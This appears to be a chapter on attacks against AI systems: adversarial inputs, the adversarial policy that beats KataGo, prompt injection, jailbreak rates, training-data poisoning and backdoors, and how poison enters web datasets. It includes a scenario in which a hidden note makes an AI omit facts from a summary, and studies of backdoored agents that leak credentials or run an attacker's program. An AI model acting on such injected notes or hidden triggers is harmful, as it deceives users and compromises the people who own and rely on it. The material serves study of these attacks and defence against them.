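A car's memory of the signs it has detected can greatly change an attacker's chances. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign 90% of the time on each. If the chances were independent, the sticker would hide the sign all ten times in only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of approaches. Memory helps the attacker when the sign is fake. A poster that fools the car only 10% of the time on each chance would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of approaches. Consecutive camera frames are not really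 independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their calculations, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported level of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the recogniser.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without stop-sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while two of them succeeded against a car that had it. The poor transfer of attacks from public recognisers to unknown commercial ones probably matters at least as much.

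The tests covered only sunny afternoons and low speeds, and the attackers did not refine their stickers against each car. Someone who bought the car and experimented for a month might do much better. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an attack will succeed as often against a finished product as it does against a laboratory model. They also suggest that decoys may be easier to get right than camouflage if a military recogniser remembers what it has detected.

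### A superhuman Go program that loses to amateurish play

Even a highly capable AI can fail in this way. The best test of this comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

KataGo is a free Go program that trained mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and users can set how many positions it examines, a number called visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

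In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but did not use its weights, which makes this a grey-box attack. They began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

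The first attacker the researchers trained won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, this attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained another.

The new attacker found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

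Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and all of it went into finding a specific mistake.

Training the original attack took thousands of GPU-days, but once the mistake was known, a person with some skill could exploit it without a computer after studying a few game records. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the strategy this way. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 online games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional-level player almost impossible to beat.

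KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This eventually worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a newer KataGo network using only 32 visits per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was a nine-round arms race in which the researchers alternately trained an attacker to beat the defended program and the program to beat the attacker. The third was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small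 neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

For each defence, they then trained new attackers against the finished program.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
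| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

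Someone could still train a program to win a large share of games against each of the three defences, but the defences gave some protection. The nine-round program almost always beat the attackers it had already played, and the separately trained attacker did very badly once the defended program searched more deeply. The separately trained attacker had used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, and the attacker from the last round had used 26%.

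The transformer result also suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises against itself rarely meets an opponent that plays badly in general but sets one effective trap, so it may never learn to recognise the trap. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs copes better with ring positions. Tseng and colleagues described a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

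Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust AI, because the rules are fixed, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program is far better than its human opponents. If great skill does not remove blind spots in Go, it would be unwise to assume that it does on a battlefield. However, the researchers could play unlimited practice games against an exact copy of the program, while an enemy may have no copy of a military system.

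### Prompt injection

Language models also have an open channel, which carries text. When someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a document, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document into one long sequence. The model bases its answer on the whole sequence.

The developer can label the parts of the input, for example by marking where the document starts and ends. Training can also teach the model to give priority to the developer's and user's words. But the same network processes the labels as more input, and the priority is only a learned tendency, so a sentence in the document can still affect the answer as an instruction would.

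Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an assistant to summarise fifty captured documents. The enemy expected this and hid a note in one of them, asking any AI that reads it to leave out everything about a certain bridge. If the model follows the note, the analyst gets a fluent summary that omits the bridge and shows no sign that anything is wrong. This could happen even on a classified, air-gapped network, because the analyst brought the document in on purpose.

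Older software had a similar problem. Attackers could type database commands into a web form, and a badly written website would run them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equally clean separation, because the same network processes both documents and instructions.

Like the attacks on images, prompt injection uses an input the system must accept and exploits how the model has learned to respond. It is easier in that the attacker needs only ordinary language, not gradients or weights, and no ε limits how much text they can add. The model may also interpret the text correctly and still fail, because it acts on words it should have treated only as information.

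The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot that can only write answers may give a bad one. An AI agent, which can use tools such as e-mail or a file store, may send private documents to the attacker or delete them. An air gap would help stop the documents from leaving, but it would not stop the agent from deleting them or writing a misleading summary.

### How often do attacks on leading models succeed?

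Some of the most detailed figures from 2026 are for jailbreaks, a closely related attack in which the user openly writes the hostile text and tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. Kiribuchi and colleagues put jailbreaks and prompt injection in the same category because both work through text that the model reads.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three of Anthropic's Claude models under two adaptive attacks. One is a single message meant to persuade the model. The other is a tree search, in which a program tries many versions of a request and builds on those that seem to work. The average success rates were 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1.

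The newest of the three models was the easiest to jailbreak. The single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, while the rate for tree search rose from 5.02% to 8.75%. Part of the increase is because Fable 5 refused more often. It answered 56.1% of the test prompts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts they answered, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The gap for persuasion remained, so Fable 5.1 was less robust to that attack.

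Attacks that did not adapt to the model fared much worse. Campaigns of 50,000 attempts that only disguised the wording of forbidden requests had confirmed success rates of 0.2% or less. Flooding a leading model with disguised requests is therefore a poor strategy, but a 0.2% success rate would still produce 100 successes in 50,000 attempts. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only one success and is not blocked after the first few hundred failures.

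These percentages measure how often jailbreaks succeed, not how often prompt injections do. A jailbreak succeeds when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. An injected instruction may be one that would be acceptable from the user, such as an instruction to forward a file, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still follow it.

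## How does poisoned training data plant a hidden fault?

An attacker who gets material into the training data can change a model's weights, whereas adversarial examples and prompt injection work on a finished model and leave its weights unchanged. The poisoning may happen months before the owner puts the model behind any security. A backdoor is usually the most useful fault to plant, because the model works normally until the attacker wants it to fail.

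### Building a backdoor

Suppose an enemy wants the drone's recogniser to mistake tanks for lorries whenever the tanks carry a certain painted mark. The mark is the trigger, so the enemy picks one that ordinary vehicles don't have. They then make pictures of marked tanks and get them into the training set with the label "lorry", for example by bribing a labeller or supplying a ready-labelled dataset.

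Training makes the link between the mark and the wrong answer. The training program reduces the average loss over all N examples, which we can split into a clean part and a poisoned part:

average loss = (L_clean + L_poisoned) / N

The model can keep its error low on both the poisoned and the clean pictures by learning to recognise tanks normally, except that it calls a tank with the mark a lorry. Calling every tank a lorry would also reduce the error on the poisoned pictures, but it would greatly increase the error on the clean ones, which include thousands of correctly labelled tanks. No clean picture contains the mark, so the clean pictures do little to correct the exception.

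For the same reason, the model passes ordinary tests, and the enemy can then paint the mark on real tanks.

In a language model, the trigger is often a word or phrase, but it can be something people wouldn't normally think of as an input. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that its developers fine-tuned on pairs of almost identical conversations. The poisoned copy in each pair had a date in 2026 and one extra action, which sent login credentials to an outsider. The agent then gave its user the same reply whatever the date, but it also leaked the credentials when the date was in 2026. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning, which an owner could set off by adapting the model to their own needs.

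Researchers have started to trace how a trigger leads to the hidden behaviour inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals showed almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other signals, which carry information from one layer to the next, could suppress it. Finding where a model recognises a trigger may therefore not be enough to disarm the trigger.

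### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that writing and planting even 0.1% of it would be impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

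The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

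The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure the gibberish, the team used perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

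The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share that was poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 43 from the top row to the bottom, yet the attack worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text.

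A second set of experiments continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a fault that made it switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but their number again mattered most. Packing many of them into one training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the link between the trigger and the switch to German.

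Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests.

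The study has important limits, most of which the team points out. They did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. Writing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might take more poison. And 13 billion weights is small for a language model today. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one easy behaviour, measured straight after the first stage of training. (Damaging a model's performance across the board is a different aim, for which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used larger shares of poison.)

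### Harmful behaviour and later safety training

Several studies from 2026 test questions that Souly and colleagues left open. In the closest one, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the raw model and then turned the model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

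All the later training used clean data. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally practised computer tasks with rewards for success. The team used two triggers. One was a strange string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the victim's own work.

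Poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, and the attack success rates after all the clean training were:

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Strange string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

To measure these rates, the team gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as a success if it worked on any of them. An 8% chance on each try would give about a 93% chance of at least one success, so the top rate could come from an agent that usually behaves normally even when the trigger is present. That may be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up many times a day, but not for one who needs the agent to fail at a particular moment.

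The backdoor was hard to notice. On prompts without the trigger, the agents gave the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models scored within one point of clean models on general tests. The attack's success also depended on how the poison was written. With the file-path trigger at the largest size, example conversations that showed the bad behaviour had a success rate of 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suspect that later training overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than it corrects a false belief.

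But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the 250-document attack. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents and used the strange string, the largest agent gave the malicious command on 1.4% of tasks, again with 32 tries each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced a lower rate, 0.8%, so chance clearly plays a part. A few hundred documents can probably plant something simple in a raw model, but there is much less evidence that they can plant a reliable, harmful action in a finished product.

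Other results suggest that later training can remove poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over its rival. At the highest dose of poison, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the brand 19 percentage points more often. After clean fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that increase remained. A model with 65 million weights kept 7.4 points of an 18.6-point increase, so the larger model recovered better here. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO switched off a backdoor from the previous stage of fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion weights. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, however, DPO made almost no difference.

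Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the later training teaches. The brand preference had no trigger and affected answers in general, so ordinary fine-tuning had many chances to change it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and DPO trained it to refuse such requests. The agents' clean training probably had little to do with the rule linking a file path to a command.

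Most of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the largest one pretrained here had 13 billion weights. The replications do support the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters, at least in fine-tuning. *SilentCall* found that the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor took hold. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent started leaking credentials without the trigger, which would make the attack much easier to discover.

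### How poison gets into the data

To poison training data through the web, an attacker needs a page that developers will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get such a page collected.

The first attack exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. The publisher checks the pages once and releases the list, and each user then downloads the pages, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy one and put up new content, which every later user downloads in place of the page the publisher checked.

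The second exploits timing. Wikipedia regularly releases a snapshot of all its articles, made by a program that goes through them in a predictable order. An attacker can work out when the program will reach an article and make a malicious edit just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

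Comment sections are a third route, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often it works. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove junk. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product:

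0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try posting comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The team did not post on any real websites, and spam protection might stop many of the comments. They also tested advertisements, which did not work because an advert's text isn't in the part of the page that the collecting program saves.

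Poison can also come from a supplier. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, although researchers have studied this route much less. A downloaded base model is riskier still, because its maker may already have poisoned it or edited the weights by hand. Editing the weights leaves no poisoned documents to find. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) studied backdoors made by changing a small number of weights after training, in models with up to 31.3 billion weights.

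An air gap does not remove a backdoor that is already in the model's weights. Staff carry the backdoor across when they copy the model onto the isolated machines, and the trigger can then arrive through a normal input such as the drone's camera. The gap would still block the download in Hu and colleagues' attack, in which the poisoned agent fetches the attacker's program.

### Provenance and filtering

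Each route has a matching defence. If the publisher of a web dataset records a digital fingerprint of every page, users can check whether the content has been swapped. This check also rejects pages that changed for innocent reasons, and it doesn't help if a page was already poisoned when its fingerprint was recorded. Saving the articles in a snapshot in random order would make it harder to time a malicious edit. To guard against poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues suggest leaving comments out when converting pages to text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

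Filters try to catch the poison, and gibberish is fairly easy to spot. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived because they read like ordinary sentences. The plain-prose poison of Hu and colleagues would probably be hard to filter for the same reason.

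Because a backdoor needs so few documents, a filter has to be very good to stop a determined attacker. In the gibberish experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not. If 2,500 reach a filter that catches 90% of them, 250 get through. Even a mediocre filter helps, because removing 60% of the poisoned documents would have defeated an attacker who had planted only 250. That attacker would then have to plant more than twice as many, which would raise the chance of being noticed.

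### Searching a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches that did best.

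In weight analysis, a tester looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. This is fast and works well on small models, especially if the tester has clean models for comparison, but it becomes less effective as models grow.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The tester picks a possible target answer y and looks for a small addition t that pushes many different inputs x towards it:

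find the t that minimises the average of L(f(x + t; w), y)

If a tiny patch makes nearly every picture come out as "lorry", the model may have a backdoor. An image classifier has a limited list of answers to check, but a language model can produce practically any text, which makes the search for a backdoor enormous. Clean models also cause false alarms, because they learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them without having planted anything.

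The programme also showed that a good test score can be very misleading. In one official round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four detectors identified every backdoored language model. Testers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was about as good as guessing. The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion weights.

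Newer scanners have had mixed results. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Tanveer's scanner correctly labelled four of five backdoored models but marked the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious", which would leave a buyer with a lot of checking to do. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that a language model and a simple detector could each spot tampered weights without seeing the original model. However, the researchers built the attack themselves and chose some of the detector's clues by looking for patterns the attack leaves, so the detector might miss a different kind of edit.

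A search can also get close to the trigger without finding it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment when the real trigger was a special deployment tag, but none of those phrases set off the backdoor. The phrases would still give a human investigator a good idea of where to look.

### Retraining and watching what the model does

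An owner who suspects a backdoor can keep training the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that this slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had planted it. More specialised methods disturb the model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour, then train that behaviour away. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which this removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because nobody can be certain that a repaired model is clean. Training a new model from scratch would remove the backdoor only if the owner also removed the poisoned data.

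Hu and colleagues think the most practical defence is to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually try to run the harmful command, so the surrounding software can block it or ask a person to approve it. This works less well for a recogniser, because the harm it does is to give a wrong answer, which the surrounding software may have no way to detect.

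### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed how a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer could use a digital signature to build such a backdoor.

A signature scheme has a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. The company takes a normal model f and delivers an altered model g:

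g(x) = the company's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
g(x) = f(x), otherwise

Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature in a realistic amount of time. The customer can test millions of inputs, and g will give the same answers as f on all of them. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures efficiently. Mathematicians haven't proved that assumption, but much of internet security depends on it.

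A customer who inspected g might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a second construction, which stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that process the input with randomly chosen features before learning from it. The company follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the result from an honestly trained model would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A customer with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor, so "undetectable" here means undetectable by any efficient test.

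Both constructions need an attacker who controls the training, which is far more power than someone posting comments on websites has. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference is fundamental. Suppose the attacker can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn the secret rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, so the backdoor never forms. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and used a rule the defender couldn't learn.

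Kaneko's proof covers working out a backdoor's rule, but not discovering that a model has a backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights and many inputs known to trigger the backdoor. An owner may have no such inputs until someone has used the backdoor against them.

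## Can flooding a learning algorithm with bad data stop it learning?

Flooding a learning algorithm with bad data is meant to make the model useless for everybody, whereas a backdoor is meant to leave it working until a trigger appears. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) calls poisoning "indiscriminate" when it lowers a model's accuracy across the board. This is a type of availability attack, and it is the strongest form of the popular argument because the attacker really does reach the learning algorithm. The attacker can usually only add examples, since changing the existing ones would mean breaking into the owner's database.

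### Volume and corruption

The word "flooding" confuses the amount of data with how wrong the data are. Extra accurate data take longer to store and process, but they don't by themselves damage learning. A team that receives ten times as many good tank photographs as it can handle can train as planned on a random tenth of them.

Even a lot of nonsense in the training data can do little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on web text mixed with random tokens. When random tokens made up 5% of the training data, the models' loss on clean text was 0.2% higher than without them. At 20%, the loss was about 1% higher, and it still fell as training went on.

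This is probably because a language model learns which token tends to follow the ones before it, and random strings hardly ever contain the beginning of a normal sentence. So the gibberish takes up training steps without teaching the model anything false about normal text.

The loss doesn't measure all the damage, though. Ru and colleagues also tried noise that favoured certain tokens. It raised the loss less than evenly spread noise did, but average accuracy on four text-classification tests fell from 71.2% without noise to 69.8%. With 20% evenly spread noise, average accuracy was 71.3%.

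An attacker can also do some damage with good data by controlling its order. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), putting 75 to 100 chosen pictures of handwritten digits at the start of training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point after the first pass through the data, and by more later. But an outsider who sends in data doesn't normally control the order in which the owner uses it.

### Breakdown points

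Carefully chosen errors do much more harm than random ones. The simplest case is an average. Suppose a sensor has produced a thousand readings of 10, and an attacker adds ten readings of 10,000:

mean = (1,000 × 10 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,010 ≈ 109

Less than 1% of the readings have made the mean almost eleven times too large. The median, the middle reading when all are in order, is still 10.

Statisticians compare methods by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker push the result as far as they like. For the mean of a large dataset it is practically zero, because a single reading can move the mean any distance if it is extreme enough. For the median it is 50%, so the attacker in this example would need more than a thousand false readings. Fewer can still shift the median slightly. If the true readings were spread evenly between 9 and 11, ten false high ones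 would move it by about 0.01.

Some learning algorithms are as vulnerable to bad data as the mean. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that an attacker who can enter values of any size can use any share of poison, however small, to corrupt least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimizing the squared errors.

Many classifiers are harder to move because there is a limit to how much one example can influence them. Training settles on weights where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. Suppose the attacker wants the model to settle on a particular set of bad weights. The clean examples pull away from those weights with average strength c, and one poisoned example can pull back with strength m at most. The attacker then needs

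poisoned examples per clean example ≥ c / m

For two-class logistic regression, a simple classifier, m is about 0.28, however extreme the poisoned example is. If c is 0.14, the attacker needs one poisoned example for every two clean ones. With fewer, no poison can produce those weights, but the attacker could aim for less damaging weights with a smaller c.

### The Kearns–Li bound

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) asks how much poison any learning algorithm could withstand. The owner wants a model with an error rate below ε. Each training example has a probability β of coming from an attacker, who knows the right answers and can submit anything. The owner can't guarantee the desired error rate once

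β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate below 10%, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. This limit holds for every algorithm, regardless of computing power or the number of examples.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose that of two rare vehicles, A and B, one is a tank and the other is a lorry, but the learner cannot determine which is which. The rare tank appears in 10% of genuine tank pictures, and the rare lorry in 10% of genuine lorry pictures.

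Say A is the tank. The training set has 1,000 genuine tank pictures, 100 of which show A, and 1,000 genuine lorry pictures, 100 of which show B. The attacker adds 100 pictures of B labelled "tank" and 100 pictures of A labelled "lorry". The learner then sees:

| Label | Common vehicles | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Lorry | 900 | 100 | 100 |

If B were the tank instead, the attacker could produce the same table. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, and one that guesses wrong will misclassify 10% of tanks and 10% of lorries. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,200 pictures, or 9.1%. Collecting a million more pictures in the same proportions wouldn't help.

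This result is too weak to support the popular argument. The learner in the example still classifies at least 90% of vehicles correctly, so the poison limits its accuracy but doesn't stop it from learning. The bound also describes the worst case, in which everything the owner knows about the rare vehicles comes from data the attacker can contaminate. One picture of A with a label the owner could trust would show how A should be labelled.

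Kearns and Li also found that an algorithm can reach a desired error rate if the poisoned share of its data is less than a quarter of that rate. For a 10% error rate, the poisoned share must be below 2.5%. The algorithm reaches the desired rate by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, but finding that rule could take an impractical amount of computing.

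The same formula can be rearranged to give the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee when a share β of its data is poison. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), this rate is about β/(1 − β) for a learner that always gives the same answer to the same input. A learner that may answer at random in doubtful cases can get close to half that rate. In the example, a learner that tossed a coin for every picture of A or B would misclassify only about 5% of vehicles. With 1% poison, the two limits are about 1% and 0.5%, so in theory a small share of poison need only cause a little damage, though real algorithms can do much worse.

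### The spam filter and the dictionary

SpamBayes was a popular e-mail filter that learned from messages marked as spam or legitimate. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how to make the filter useless by sending it spam.

The filter gives every word a spam score. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, the basic score is

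s / (s + h)

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "quarterly" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker now sends 101 messages that contain "quarterly", and the owner correctly marks them as spam. The share s rises from zero to 101/5,101, or about 2%, while h stays at 0.2%. The word's score jumps to 0.91. (The real filter also adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen.)

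The attacker doesn't have to know which words matter, because each message can contain an entire dictionary. The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in online discussion groups. The second list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would have switched it off.

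The attack was larger than it sounds at 1% of messages. At 2%, the attack mail contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting the length of training messages would have made the attack much harder, though the attacker could then have spread the words over more messages.

The researchers also tried a focused attack that blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They changed how the filter classified 60% of target messages, using 300 attack messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the words in each target.

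### Deep networks need much more poison

Deep networks, the many-layered models behind modern AI, have been harder to ruin. Lu and colleagues found in their 2022 paper that simple attacks, such as giving examples the wrong labels, often failed against deep networks. The 2023 paper used a stronger method, in which the attacker first calculates damaging weights directly, then designs poisoned pictures whose effect on those weights during training cancels the effect of the clean data. The attacker must know the clean training data and the kind of model.

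The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, with the amount of poison given as a percentage of the clean data.

| Model and pictures | Accuracy without poison | Lost at 3% | Lost at 10% | Lost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
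| ResNet-18, photographs in ten classes | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, a harder set of photographs | 66.7% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

Losing 13.7 points would force the owner to withdraw the model in many uses, but the damage to the deep networks levels off quickly. With as many poisoned pictures as clean ones, ResNet-18 still classified about 77% of photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

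Some of the damage also came from pictures with values outside the range found in the clean data. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within that range, the loss at 10% poison fell from 63.8 to 26.8 points for logistic regression and from 20.1 to 12.5 for the small convolutional network. An owner could check for out-of-range values automatically.

General damage takes so much more poison than a backdoor because the poison has to outweigh the clean data. To make the model misclassify ordinary tanks, not just those with a trigger, an attacker has to outweigh all the correctly labelled ones. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, and 3% of that is 7.8 billion, over 18,000 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. This is only a rough comparison, because the 3% figure comes from work on pictures.

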